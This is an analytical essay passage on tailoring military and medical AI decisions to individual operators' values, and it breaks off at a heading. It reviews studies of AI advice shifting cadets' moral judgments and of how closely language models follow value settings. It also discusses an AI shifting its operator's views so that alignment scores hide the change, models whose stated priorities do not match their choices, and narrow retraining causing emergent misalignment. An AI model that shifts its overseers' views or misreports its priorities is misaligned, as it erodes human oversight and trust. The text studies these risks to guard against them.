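The fall in hitting and kicking could be due to chance. The other changes are too large for that, but the training may not have caused them. The whole brigade received it, so the study compares an earlier period with a later one, and anything else that changed in between could have produced them. A randomised trial would have used a lottery to decide which companies were trained first, then compared trained and untrained soldiers over the same months of war.

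The fighting may have changed. In August, 50% of the soldiers had been attacked or ambushed since arriving in Iraq. The figure was only 51% among those surveyed after the training, though they had been there for most of a year. This suggests that the later months were calmer for many of them, and calmer soldiers might have damaged less property even without training. Warner and colleagues counter that in the 2007 survey, soldiers who had been in Iraq longer behaved worse and were less willing to report a comrade. The later sample had also seen more of some traumatic things, including dead Americans. Their reply has some force, but only a comparison with an untrained group could settle the question.

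The soldiers may also have learned which answers were expected, since their own leaders had recently told them how the unit should behave and the forms relied entirely on self-reports. Anonymity and the three-month delay reduce this problem but don't remove it. Anonymity also prevented the researchers from tracking individuals across surveys.

All of this weakens the claim that the training worked, but it gives much less support to the assumption that an old profile stays accurate. Willingness to report mistreatment rose by 23 percentage points, so if the two samples represent the same brigade, at least 23 in every 100 soldiers must have changed their answer within a year. A machine that had learned from them in August would have been out of date by spring, whether their answers changed because of the training, because the streets were quieter or because they knew which answer their sergeant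 wanted.

Some priorities may be harder to shift than others. In the research that Bell summarised for the Red Cross in 2024, part-time training changed future officers' views about the mission but barely changed how they weighed civilians against their own unit. This is somewhat reassuring for the designers, because the choice at the house is mainly between villagers and comrades, and a weekend course would probably not make that part of a profile out of date.

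Conduct may also depend on the current commander. In the veterans' accounts Bell collected, units gave civilians more priority when their leaders stressed the ethical reasons for protecting them. If the leaders were the cause, an operator may behave differently after transferring to a new unit, and a profile from the old unit would not reflect the change.

### When the AI advises the person it learns from

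An AI that works beside its operator can influence the operator's views. Tossell and colleagues randomly assigned 62 American cadets to work with a humanoid robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control simulation for three months. The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians to sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers. Sacrificing more civilians meant fewer deaths in total.

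Each of the 62 cadets first chose without advice. A robot or human adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 cadets changed their answer, 49% of those advised by the robot and 48% of those advised by the human. When the same adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original answer, and the other 14 finished with a different one. About a third of all 62 cadets finished with an answer that protected civilians more than their first, and one finished with an answer that protected them less.

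No group answered three times without advice, so some of the cadets might have changed their answers anyway. But ordinary wavering would have gone in both directions, and after the second recommendation every change was towards protecting civilians. Everyone received the two recommendations in the same order, so the final shift towards civilians may reflect only which advice came last. Since nobody received advice from a stranger, the experiment can't show whether three months of teamwork made the advisers more persuasive.

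The cadets rarely said they were simply obeying. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Most gave their own reasons for their new answers, such as the number of lives saved or the innocence of civilians. An engineer reading those explanations would have taken each answer in turn as the cadet's sincere view.

Tossell and colleagues call the swing back a "moral rebound" and see it as a sign that people reassert their own values. This interpretation is optimistic, because the cadets swung back only after the adviser recommended something different. An AI matched to its operator would keep giving similar advice, so the operator might never have that reason to swing back.

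Suppose an AI updates its profile from decisions that it has itself advised on. Let *x* be the weight the operator gives a villager and *y* the weight in the profile. After each round of decisions, the operator moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the AI's weight, and the profile moves a fraction *b* of the way towards the operator's:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+a(y_t-x_t),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+b(x_t-y_t)$$

When *a* and *b* are small, the two weights converge on:

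$$\frac{b\,x_0+a\,y_0}{a+b}$$

If an operator starts at 1 and a profile wrongly starts at 0.2, with *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0.3, both move toward 0.8. After five rounds they are only about 0.06 apart. A test would then show an excellent match, but partly because the operator has changed and now gives a villager a fifth less weight than before. At the house, with β at 1, this operator would go in on foot 80% of the time instead of 88%.

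The fractions are invented, and one answer to a questionnaire doesn't show that advice permanently shifts a person's weights. But the problem exists for any *a* above zero, and an alignment score can't detect it because it only measures how close the operator and the AI are. To prevent it, engineers could record the operator's choice before showing the AI's recommendation and update the profile from those choices alone. This wouldn't remove influence that carries over from earlier cases, so they should also keep the profile made before the operator first used the AI and compare later profiles with it.

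### What a profile should record

The evidence suggests that people's priorities are fairly settled but sometimes shift after training or hard experience, and that their answers contain a good deal of noise. Cohn and colleagues are probably right that something stable exists, but they have less reason to think that one session is enough to identify it.

Repeated measurement deals with the noise, provided that the sessions fall on different days. Suppose a person's answers vary from day to day with standard deviation σ<sub>d</sub>, because of sleep or mood, and from probe to probe with standard deviation σ<sub>p</sub>. With *n* probes on each of *d* days, the typical error in the person's average score is:

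$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_d^2}{d}+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{dn}}$$

If σ<sub>d</sub> is 0.1 and σ<sub>p</sub> is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, then 36 probes in one sitting leave an error of about 0.11. Splitting them into 12 probes on each of three days reduces the error to about 0.08. Adding probes to a single session cannot bring the error below 0.1, because every answer shares that day's mood. Researchers should repeat a few identical probes each day to see how often the person contradicts themselves.

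Every profile should be dated and should expire. It should also record the conditions of each session: how much the operator had slept, whether the unit had recently fought or lost someone, how angry the operator was on a standard scale, who was in command, any ethics training since the last session, and whether the AI had already given advice on similar cases. Then an engineer could exclude answers from the week after a friend's death, or at least check whether they differ from the rest.

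New training, a new commander or heavy combat should each trigger another measurement. If the new answers fall within the operator's usual spread, engineers can add them to the average. If they fall outside it, the machine should keep to the institution's minimum protections for civilians until a second session, some weeks later, shows whether the change has lasted. A lasting change could mean that the operator has learned something or that the war has made them callous, and the measurements can't show which. So before the machine uses the new profile, the operator and the commander who signs for it should compare the old and new decisions on the same test cases, and the operator should explain what changed.

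## How an operator's views carry over into the AI's decisions

Once engineers have an operator profile, they can work out how much a difference between two operators would change what a machine does. In an invented example, a machine can do each task by a fast method or a slow one. The slow method adds 3 units of risk to its own side and removes the risk that the fast method poses to civilians. That civilian risk varies from task to task, and every level from 0 to 20 units is equally common. The machine picks the slow method whenever the civilian risk, multiplied by the operator's weight on civilians, exceeds 3. For any weight *w* above 0.15, the share of tasks it does slowly is:

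$$1-\frac{3}{20w}$$

The table applies this to an operator who gives civilians the same weight as the machine's own side, an operator who gives them a fifth as much, and two ways of pooling the two operators' values.

| Weight on civilians | Tasks done slowly | Civilian risk left, per task | Risk added to own side, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 0.23 | 2.55 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 5.63 | 0.75 |
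| 0.6, the average of the two | 75% | 0.63 | 2.25 |
| 1 and 0.2, taking turns | 55% | 2.93 | 1.65 |

Replacing the first operator with the second lowers the risk to the machine's own side by 1.8 units per task and raises the risk to civilians by 5.4. Averaging the weights produces a machine that behaves much more like the first operator's than the second's, while alternating between the operators produces behavior halfway between the two.

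A small error in the weight can matter much more for some operators than for others. If engineers measure the first operator at 0.95 instead of 1, the machine protects civilians in 84% of tasks instead of 85%. For the second operator, the same error of 0.05 moves the figure from 25% to either 40% or zero, depending on its direction. So the profiles of operators who care least about civilians need the most careful measurement.

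### How many probes it takes

Suppose an operator answers probes drawn from the same range of tasks and picks the slow method half the time. The formula above then gives a weight of 0.3. The simple margin-of-error formula for surveys also works for a single operator, with the number of probes in place of the number of people. With 12 probes, the margin on that 50% is about 28 percentage points either way, so the weight could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.69. With 40 probes, the margin shrinks to about 15 points, and the weight lies between 0.23 and 0.43.

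This fits Cohn and colleagues' finding that about 12 probes were too few. They estimated that 30 to 50 were needed. Even with 50, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, too wide to distinguish an operator who protects civilians half the time from one who does so 60% of the time.

Engineers could learn more from each probe by choosing it based on earlier answers. If an operator always switched methods at the same level of civilian risk, each probe could halve the range where that level might lie, and five would locate it to within about 0.6 units. Real people waver near their switching point, so engineers would have to repeat questions there, but they would still waste fewer questions on cases the operator finds easy.

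Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of what forced choices can reveal about one person. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, they wrote 50 clinical dilemmas that set four values against each other: respecting the patient's wishes, doing the patient good, avoiding harm, and justice. Twenty-five American physicians each answered every case once. A statistical test could distinguish only 11 physicians' priorities from equal weight on all four values. Some of the other 14 may have weighed the values equally, but 50 answers were too few to tell.

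More probes would not help if researchers are wrong about what each probe measures. When other physicians labeled the values each option promoted or violated, their labels matched the originals 70% of the time. Chandak's team had also given the dilemmas to 12 language models. With the new labels, the same answers produced the same top-ranked value for only six models and the same full ranking for only two. An operator's profile could be wrong for the same reason, even if the operator patiently answered every probe.

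### Whether the model follows the setting

An accurate profile matters only if the AI acts on it. Tests of this start from the 2024 medical triage dataset in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, which has 62 scenarios covering six attributes. Each scenario offers one option that is high on an attribute and one that is low. Researchers set a target of high or low and counted how often the model picked the matching option.

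Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, performed best of four small open models. With the method that counts votes from opposite instructions, it matched high targets 83.0% of the time and low targets 86.4%. Most of the improvement came from the votes against an option, and five votes from the target instruction alone did no better than asking once. Another of the four models, Falcon, matched high targets less often when votes from opposite instructions were counted (46.5%) than with no instruction (60.6%).

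These figures also depend on the labels. In one scenario, a medic with an inexperienced assistant faces six wounded soldiers. The medic can give all six a moderate chance of survival, or give three a high chance and leave the other three to the assistant with a low chance. The dataset labels the second choice as high in risk aversion. That label is defensible because the second choice can make the number of survivors more predictable, but many medics would call it the bigger gamble for the three left to the assistant. A model marked wrong on this scenario might still be applying a sensible definition of caution.

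*ALIGN* tested newer models on the same six attributes using plain instructions. Four general-purpose models averaged between 66% and 75% accuracy, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, did no better than one with 7 billion. Kaleido, a specialised model that judges whether an option supports or opposes a given value, reached 83%. It was right every time on protocol focus, the tendency to stick to the rules, but was right half the time on fairness, which is no better than guessing.

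Models differed widely on the same attribute, which the averages don't show. Mistral, which stopped treating the injured thief first once it was set to high "moral desert", matched its targets on that attribute 83% of the time. Qwen, a larger model, matched them 67% of the time. On risk aversion, however, Qwen scored 88% and Mistral 56%. An engineer who swapped one model for the other would change how the system treats patients like the thief, even if the operator profile stayed the same.

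### The pull of the model's own habits

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, found frequent labelling errors in the 2024 dataset, so they corrected it and expanded it to 200 scenarios. They also tested stronger models, whose choices changed less with the setting. The table restates their results, with the 2024 result for comparison, as the share of cases in which the model picked the high option under each of two opposite settings. The last column shows the difference between the two shares.

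| Model and method | Set to high | Set to low | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, votes for and against (original 62 scenarios) | 83% | 14% | 69 points |
| GPT-4, plain instruction | 85.5% | 85.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-4o, plain instruction | 88% | 78% | 10 points |
| GPT-4o, majority of three reasoned answers | 89% | 50.5% | 38.5 points |
| GPT-4o, DecisionFlow | 90.5% | 32% | 58.5 points |

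Given a plain instruction, GPT-4 would have made the same mix of decisions for two operators with opposite priorities. Its 85.5% accuracy on high targets came entirely from a tendency to pick the high option regardless of the target. A developer who tested only high targets would have concluded that the profile was working.

Operators' views carry over unevenly because the high options tend to be the impartial, rule-following or life-maximising ones. The AI reflects the views of operators who share those priorities, but for operators who reject them, it decides as somebody else would. On fairness, this protects patients, because a low setting means favouring one's own group. The protection is unintended, however, and better steering weakens it.

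DecisionFlow steers better by breaking the decision into steps. The model lists the relevant facts about each option, scores how much each fact matters to the target attribute, drops the minor facts, and picks the option with the highest total. Three people checked 80 cases and found that the scoring and dropping step went wrong most often. In one failure, the model calculated 1.26 for the first option and 1.17 for the second, then picked the second.

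### Mixed and moderate profiles

Real operators have several priorities at once, and many of them are moderate. *Steerable Pluralism* tested profiles with up to six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and authority, each at one of seven levels. The model had to choose between chatbot replies to questions from an online forum. The best method picked the reply closest to the profile about 59% of the time, compared with about 55% for plain instructions and roughly 50% for guessing. A model with 70 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion by less than a percentage point. The labels, which combined the judgments of three online workers per reply, may be part of the problem, but 59% is still a very weak basis for delegating decisions about casualties.

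In Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues' *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), language models did worst when choosing for a person with moderate risk tolerance. The study had AI systems choose among four insurance plans for each of three invented people, with low, medium and high tolerance for risk. GPT-5, GPT-4 and a case-based system all scored about 89% overall. The two language models were almost perfect for the low- and high-tolerance people, which implies that they were right only about 70% of the time for the person in between, for whom the case-based system did better.

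Mainali's team suspect that the problem comes from ordinary language, since it is hard to describe a medium appetite for risk without using the words for a high or a low one. The case-based system takes the appetite for risk as a number. Kitware's rating method also compares the options with a number, so it should avoid the problem too. This is a good reason to keep the operator's profile out of the prompt.

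The most relevant evidence comes from McVay and colleagues, who studied 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics. The matched AI came significantly closer to its targets than the baseline AI on all four triage attributes, on pairs of attributes, and on four-part profiles taken from actual participants. This held across several language models. So at least some of a real medic's priorities carry over. But the baseline had no information about the operator, so beating it is a modest test, and the result doesn't show how often the AI and the medic would treat the same patient first.

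### Giving the model a number

More recent work replaces descriptions such as "high fairness" with an explicit trade-off. In emergency triage, if missing an emergency is *c* times as bad as sending somebody to hospital unnecessarily, the model should send the patient whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds:

$$\frac{1}{1+c}$$

At a ratio of 5 the threshold is about 17%, and at a ratio of one tenth it is about 91%. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* gave models a range of ratios and used 1,248 case variants to work out the ratio each model's decisions implied. GPT-5.4 and the DeepSeek models with reasoning followed the instruction closely across most of the range. The implied ratios of the smallest models without reasoning barely changed. Those of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always shifted in the right direction but by less than instructed, especially at extreme ratios.

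This is a large improvement on the 2025 results, so a capable model can now adopt an operator's stated trade-off fairly faithfully. The damping in the Claude models would make unusual operators look more ordinary. In the invented example, if a model turned a weight of 0.2 into 0.4, the machine would protect civilians in 62.5% of tasks instead of 25%. Most people would welcome that error, but damping would also lower the weight of an unusually protective operator.

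*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found worse results on a harder task. Models could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision, and the study specified a penalty for each kind of error and for deferring. GPT-5 usually moved towards the requested trade-offs, but moved away from them in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning effort and 25% with minimal effort. DeepSeek R1, an older reasoning model, moved away from them more often than any other model tested. These models predate GPT-5.4 and had three options instead of two, so either difference could explain the gap between the two studies.

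Asking a model about its priorities is a poor way to check them. When Yamin's team asked GPT-5, running at minimal reasoning effort, what costs it was applying, its answers fitted only 24% of its decisions, while costs inferred from its choices fitted 82%. Commanders therefore have another reason to judge a profile by the decisions it produces on test cases.

### How a skew can grow

An operator makes a limited number of decisions, but an armed force can copy one profile onto many machines. Suppose that, in the invented example, 50 machines each do 20 tasks with the second operator's weight of 0.2. Together they expose civilians to about 5,400 more units of risk than machines that weigh both sides equally. Fifty separate operators would also make mistakes, but some would be too cautious and others not cautious enough, while machines sharing a profile would repeat the same mistake across all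 1,000 tasks.

Machines can also be more consistent than the people they copy. At the house, the operator who counts a villager as a fifth of a soldier still goes in on foot 40% of the time, and the even-handed operator does so 88% of the time. If each machine always takes the option its operator values most, the first operator's machine never goes in on foot and the second's always does. The difference grows from 48 percentage points to 100, even though neither profile contains an error.

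Chandak's team asked each of 12 language models about 50 medical dilemmas ten times, and the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the cases. The physicians were much more divided, and in 24 of the cases neither option had more than 70% support among them. Four models gave the patient's wishes between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. A patient who disliked such advice from one doctor could ask another, but if the whole hospital used one of those models, the second opinion would be the same as the first.

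A skew can also appear when the AI faces situations the probes did not cover. Suppose the probes in the invented example included civilian risks only up to 10 units. Every operator with a weight of 0.3 or less would choose the fast method each time, so their records would be identical. Yet on real tasks, with risks up to 20, those operators would protect civilians anywhere from never to half the time. The machine's conduct in the most dangerous tasks would then depend on the software's default assumptions, which the operator did not choose.

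Cohn's team met a milder version of this problem and concluded after their first full trial that their AI systems needed training on more of the situations that could arise. McVay's team had more encouraging results with human medics, whose answers to the probes predicted whom they treated first and whom they evacuated in a virtual-reality exercise with far fewer constraints. This suggests that the probes capture something about medics that holds beyond the questionnaire, at least within triage. Whether an AI built from those answers would carry the same priorities into an unfamiliar setting has to be tested separately.

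A change to the setting that looks harmless can affect when an AI defers to a person. When Yamin's team added the true probability of illness to the prompt, the models had better information, but they also became less inclined to defer, as though deferring now carried a larger penalty. If an army fitted its machines with a new sensor, they might likewise hand fewer hard cases back to a person, even though nobody had changed the profile.

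Retraining a model poses a different risk, which researchers call "emergent misalignment". Training on a narrow task can change a model's conduct in areas that the training never touched. Chandak's team cite a *Nature* paper from January 2026 on the effect and call for research into whether developers can steer a model's values without causing it. If engineers trained a model on thousands of choices by an operator who gives little weight to villagers, the model might also become careless about prisoners or less honest in its reports. This is conjecture, since the known cases involved other kinds of training data.

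Most of the systems described here avoid this risk because they put the profile in an instruction or a separate calculation and leave the model unchanged. This is another reason to prefer those methods. A developer who retrains a model on one operator's choices should test it before and after on subjects unrelated to the profile.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have trained a system on the views of the soldiers and Marines surveyed in Iraq, or measured how much those views would affect an AI's decisions. McVay's experiments come closest, but they measured medics' triage priorities, and the participants did not respond to the survey's statements about torture or noncombatants.

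Existing figures are not enough to estimate how soldiers' views would carry over into an AI's decisions. Suppose an engineer set the AI to "high" for the 25% of soldiers who said they would risk their own safety to help a noncombatant, and to "low" for everybody else. If GPT-4o followed these settings as well as it followed the triage ones, it would choose the protective option about 80% of the time with a plain instruction and 47% of the time with DecisionFlow. The steering method alone would make a difference of more than 30 percentage points, even though the soldiers' views were the same. There is also no evidence that the accuracy measured on triage attributes would hold for decisions about whom to attack.

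A direct experiment would be fairly simple to set up. Researchers could recruit soldiers with a wide range of views, and have them respond to the 2006 statements and to probes with specific numbers of soldiers and villagers at risk. Half of each soldier's probes would go into a profile. The matched AI, the baseline AI and the soldier would then all answer the other half, along with some cases well outside the range of the first. From these answers the researchers could estimate each soldier's weight on civilians, *x*, and the matched AI's weight, *y*, and fit a line across all the soldiers:

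$$y=a+bx$$

If *b* is 1, differences between soldiers carry over in full. If it is near zero, the AI mostly follows its own habits, and if it is above 1, the AI exaggerates the differences.

The researchers would have to allow for noise in the soldiers' answers, or they could mistake unreliable measurement for an AI that resists its operators' views. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, the correlation between ratings a week apart was 0.66. If soldiers' estimated weights correlated just as weakly between the two halves of the probes, an AI that followed its profiles perfectly would still produce a *b* of only about 0.66.

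## Whether operators trust an AI that shares their views, and whether they should

DARPA wants an AI to adopt its operator's views because it expects operators to trust such an AI with hard decisions. Researchers on its In the Moment program have tested this in several trials. Participants usually answer triage probes, read the decisions of an unidentified decision-maker, and then rate how much they trust it and say whether they would delegate to it. If DARPA is right, trust and willingness to delegate should rise with the alignment score between the participant and the decision-maker.

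### From no effect to a small one

In the first structured trial, the alignment score did not significantly predict trust for either volume of life (trying to save as many people as possible) or quality of life (favouring patients who will function well afterwards). Cohn and colleagues recruited 32 people, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics, who worked through scenarios as text and in virtual reality. Cohn's team found that the trial had too few probes and unclear trade-offs, which could have hidden a real link. The trial was also small. If each person had given a single rating, a study of 32 people would miss a true correlation of 0.22 about three times in four. Several ratings per person improve those odds, but the result is still weak evidence against DARPA's hypothesis.

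The next study made the stakes clearer and showed participants the options the AI had rejected as well as the ones it had chosen. This time alignment predicted both trust and willingness to delegate for volume of life, but the results for quality of life were weak and inconsistent. When the researchers rescored the same answers with their calibration method, alignment predicted trust and delegation for quality of life too.

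This reanalysis is weaker evidence than a new trial, because the researchers already knew which result had disappointed them. If the first scoring had found a link for quality of life, they would have had less reason to change it. Scoring the answers a second time also created another opportunity for a link to appear by chance, and nobody can calculate how much that matters here without knowing what else the team would have tried. The calibration method has a separate justification, which is that it avoids relying on experts' opinions of what each answer reveals. To settle the matter, researchers would have to fix the scoring in advance and test new people on quality of life.

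Smith and colleagues ran a simpler pilot with 263 civilians who had no triage training. Each participant made a choice, then saw a decision-maker make the same or the opposite choice in a similar case. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the choices matched. The correlation between agreement and trust was 0.15 among participants from Reddit and 0.22 among those from Amazon Mechanical Turk.

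The pilot also varied whether participants could see an explanation. Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations help most when people already agree with the AI, but their estimates suggest the opposite. Having no explanation, rather than one behind a button, lowered the odds of a higher rating by 36% when the AI disagreed with the participant and by about 10% when it agreed. Neither the drop nor the difference was statistically significant, so the pilot doesn't settle when explanations matter. It would be good if they mattered most in disagreements, since that is when an operator needs to find out whether the AI has noticed something they missed.

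### A weak correlation and a lopsided choice

The best evidence so far comes from McVay and colleagues, who studied 64 US military medical personnel from the Virginia Air National Guard and an Army division in Hawaii. They measured each participant's attributes, then had the participant rate the most similar available AI profile (the matched AI), the least similar one and a baseline AI. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the AIs differed on one attribute and 0.23 when they differed on several. When participants had to choose between the matched AI and the baseline, they delegated to the matched one 85% of the time, the higher of DARPA's two stated targets for the second phase.

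A correlation of 0.22 means that alignment accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. The two results are compatible because ratings also reflect how generous each person is, while a forced choice compares two AIs in the eyes of the same person. Suppose every medic rates the matched AI *d* points above the baseline, and medics' ratings of any one AI have a standard deviation of *s*. With equal numbers of ratings for the two AIs, the correlation between being matched and being trusted is:

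$$r=\frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2+4s^2}}$$

If *d* is half a point and *s* is 1.1 points, *r* is only 0.22, yet every medic in this example would choose the matched AI. The real study had a third AI and noisier preferences, but a small, consistent preference would produce the same pattern.

Most of these medics therefore preferred the matched AI, but the 85% doesn't measure how strongly. A medic who rates the matched AI 2 out of 5 and the baseline 1.5 distrusts both, but still counts in favour of matching. The medics could also choose only between the two AIs. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) treats delegation as one of several ways to manage uncertainty, along with following a rule and proceeding in small steps. Some of these medics might have preferred the standard triage protocol to either AI.

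### Replications, and a medic who was a machine

*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, by Summerville, de Visser and colleagues, appeared in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in October 2025. According to Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, it found that both online participants and military triage experts were more likely to trust and delegate to AIs they perceived as deciding the way they would. The result extends the finding to a second population. But perceived similarity is a looser measure than an alignment score, because people who already like a decision-maker may conclude that it thinks as they do. Four of the 2025 paper's six authors also worked on McVay's study, so the two studies are not independent.

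Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials the same month at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire, using DARPA's hardware and methods. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, researchers measured medics' priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. The medics reviewed the decisions of a lead medic whose priorities were either close to theirs or far from them, and said whether they would trust that medic enough to delegate. They learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI. Dstl announced the trials in March 2026 without giving results. Its list of attributes includes quality of life, so the data could show whether the link that Cohn's team found by rescoring also appears in new participants.

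Not telling participants that the decision-maker is an AI separates the effect of shared priorities from their feelings about AI. But a medic who would hand patients to a like-minded colleague may not be willing to hand them to software. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, and another in which people delegated more readily to an AI because it seemed less likely to act in its own interest. Either attitude could affect delegation more than shared priorities do. A trial for a system that will act unsupervised should therefore include a group who know from the start that they are dealing with an AI.

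### Similarity is not rightness

Even a perfect correlation between alignment and trust would not show that the trust was deserved. An alignment score measures how much the AI resembles its operator, so an operator with poor judgment or callous views would trust an AI that shares them. At the house, a lieutenant who counts a villager's life as a fifth of a soldier's might ask a matched AI for a recommendation and be told to use mortars. This would feel like a second opinion, but it would only repeat the lieutenant's own.

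Agreement can still be evidence of accuracy, depending on how good the operator is. Take yes-or-no questions that have a right answer. The operator is right with probability *p*, the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. The probability that they agree is:

$$pa+(1-p)(1-a)=(1-p)+(2p-1)a$$

| How often the operator is right | Agreement with an AI that is right 60% of the time | Agreement with an AI that is right 80% of the time | Agreement with an exact copy of the operator |
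|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59% | 77% | 100% |
| 60% | 52% | 56% | 100% |
| 40% | 48% | 44% | 100% |

Agreement helps an excellent operator tell a good independent AI from a mediocre one, but it barely helps a mediocre operator, and an operator who is wrong more often than right will agree less with the better AI. Whatever the operator's quality, an AI that copies the operator's views will agree with them most. If an operator is right on 60 of 100 questions, the copy repeats all 40 mistakes. An independent AI with 80% accuracy contradicts this operator 44 times and is right in 32 of those cases. An operator who chose the AI that agreed with them more often would choose the copy and lose those 32 corrections.

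The danger is greater if people already trust AI too easily. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues from experiments on serious decisions that an AI serving human goals will often need to estimate how much its user overtrusts it and counter that overtrust. In the Moment uses greater willingness to delegate as a measure of success. Those aims are compatible only if somebody also checks whether the extra delegation improves the decisions.

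### When there is no agreed answer

Defenders of matching can reply that the trials cover only cases where trusted experts disagree and no right answer exists. If two courses of action are equally defensible, an AI that takes the one its operator prefers makes no error, so an independent AI would have none to catch. On this view, similarity is a sensible basis for trust in such cases because the choices can't be judged on accuracy.

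The reply works for probes such as search or stay, but not where the duty to treat by medical need already determines the answer. The British trials partly avoid this problem by asking about affiliation only when all injuries are comparable. In the field, the AI would also face many questions that have right answers, such as whether a patient's airway is blocked. An operator who trusts the AI because it shares their priorities may stop checking its medical judgments.

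However, Keswani and colleagues report 2025 research by Borders, Leung and Condon in which medics were willing to delegate to colleagues with a different tolerance for personal risk, as long as it fell within an acceptable professional range. Medics who ignored group membership in their own triage, though, were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favoured their in-group. So the medics' trust depended on a moral standard as well as on similarity to themselves.

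That finding supports the defenders less than it seems to. If medics accept anyone whose attitude to personal risk falls within a professional range, an armed force could use one setting within that range instead of a separate profile for each operator. The medics who refused already treated patients impartially, so their refusals are not evidence that biased medics would object to an AI that shares their bias.

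### What people mean by an AI that thinks like them

The same position paper argues that researchers should build AI that reasons as its user would with enough time and information, and that can explain this reasoning truthfully. It reports a survey of 150 Americans about three kinds of AI, which respondents were told to assume were equally accurate. One could not explain itself, another explained reasoning that felt foreign, and the third reasoned like a thoughtful, informed person. A statistically significant majority preferred the third kind in 5 of 16 areas, including military targeting, medical allocation and advice on moral dilemmas.

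This supports operator profiles less than it appears to. The popular option described "a thoughtful, informed person", who need not share the participant's values, so an AI built to an institution's standard could fit the description just as well. The wording also made that option sound better than the others. In a more direct question about self-driving cars and kidney allocation, just over a quarter of participants said it was essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information. Keswani and colleagues add that such preferences are not enough to justify using AI in these areas.

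Learning the reasoning an operator endorses when calm and rested is still better than copying the operator. An operator could examine the profile, find a bias they dislike, and ask engineers to remove it. But people can endorse bad reasoning even when calm and rested, and some of the soldiers who accepted torture in surveys would presumably have accepted it in that state too.

Sharing someone's reasons is different from reaching their decision. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested which matters more with 121 people in Britain and the United States. A questionnaire measured each person's values, and three AI advisers then answered eight everyday dilemmas. For someone who puts friendship ahead of achievement and must choose between a friend's party and preparing for work, the advisers would respond as follows:

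| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matches decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care |
| Matches the decision only | Go to the party | It shows competence and strengthens your reputation |
| Matches the reasons only | Stay home and prepare | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself |

When participants chose whom to ask for advice, they picked the adviser that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. When they considered the same advisers for new tasks, none had a clear lead. The share of participants who refused all three rose from 12% for consulting an adviser to 27% for letting it draft a message and 38% for letting it act on their behalf.

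These were everyday problems, and Park's team inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it, so some participants may have agreed with the recommendation that supposedly opposed them. The first task also required participants to pick an adviser, while the later ones let them refuse. Despite these limitations, the refusals are directly relevant to the 85% in McVay's study, where medics had to pick one of two AIs. When Park's participants could refuse, they turned down all three advisers in more than a third of the decisions about letting one act.

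The 40% result also suggests a way to restore the check that matching removes. Before an operator approves a course of action, the AI could make the best case for the alternative in terms of the operator's own values. It could tell the lieutenant who cares most about the squad that a neighbourhood may turn against the soldiers who patrol it if villagers are wounded. This would be more useful than simply agreeing, but the same technique could easily be used to manipulate operators, and cadets readily changed life-and-death judgments after advice. The AI should therefore make the opposing case whichever way the operator is leaning.

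### When different values are good enough

People often delegate sensibly to others who do not share their values, such as a financial adviser who charges more than they would like. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses when this is rational. It compares how close the agent's values are to the delegator's, how accurate the agent's beliefs are, and the agent's "reach", meaning the options and problems it can access.

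In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it every time earns her 2 on average. She can instead let Bob decide, after he learns one amount that is not in the box. If Bob shared her values, this would earn her about 2.33. But Bob values each amount either 4 higher or 3 lower than she does, and she doesn't know which. He sometimes opens boxes she would want shut and leaves shut some she would want opened, so her average falls to about 1.92, slightly less than she earns without him. If Bob's information were slightly better or his values slightly closer to hers, Alice should delegate to him.

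Herrmann and colleagues prove that a person should hand over every possible decision to an agent only if they would come to share its preferences after learning what it believes and values. Delegating only a particular kind of decision requires much less alignment. The proof assumes that both parties are perfectly consistent and maximise expected value. Neither medics nor language models meet these assumptions, but the distinction between delegating every decision and delegating only some is still useful.

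Applied to triage, the analysis shows that choosing an AI that shares the operator's values can be a mistake even by those values. Suppose such an AI misjudges injuries and so picks what the operator would consider the wrong patient in 15 of 100 cases. A second AI picks the wrong patient in 10 cases because its priorities are somewhat different, and in 3 others because it misjudges injuries. The operator should prefer the second AI, which makes 13 bad decisions rather than 15. But a trial that showed only how each AI prioritized patients, not who lived, would make the first look better.

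### A test of deserved trust

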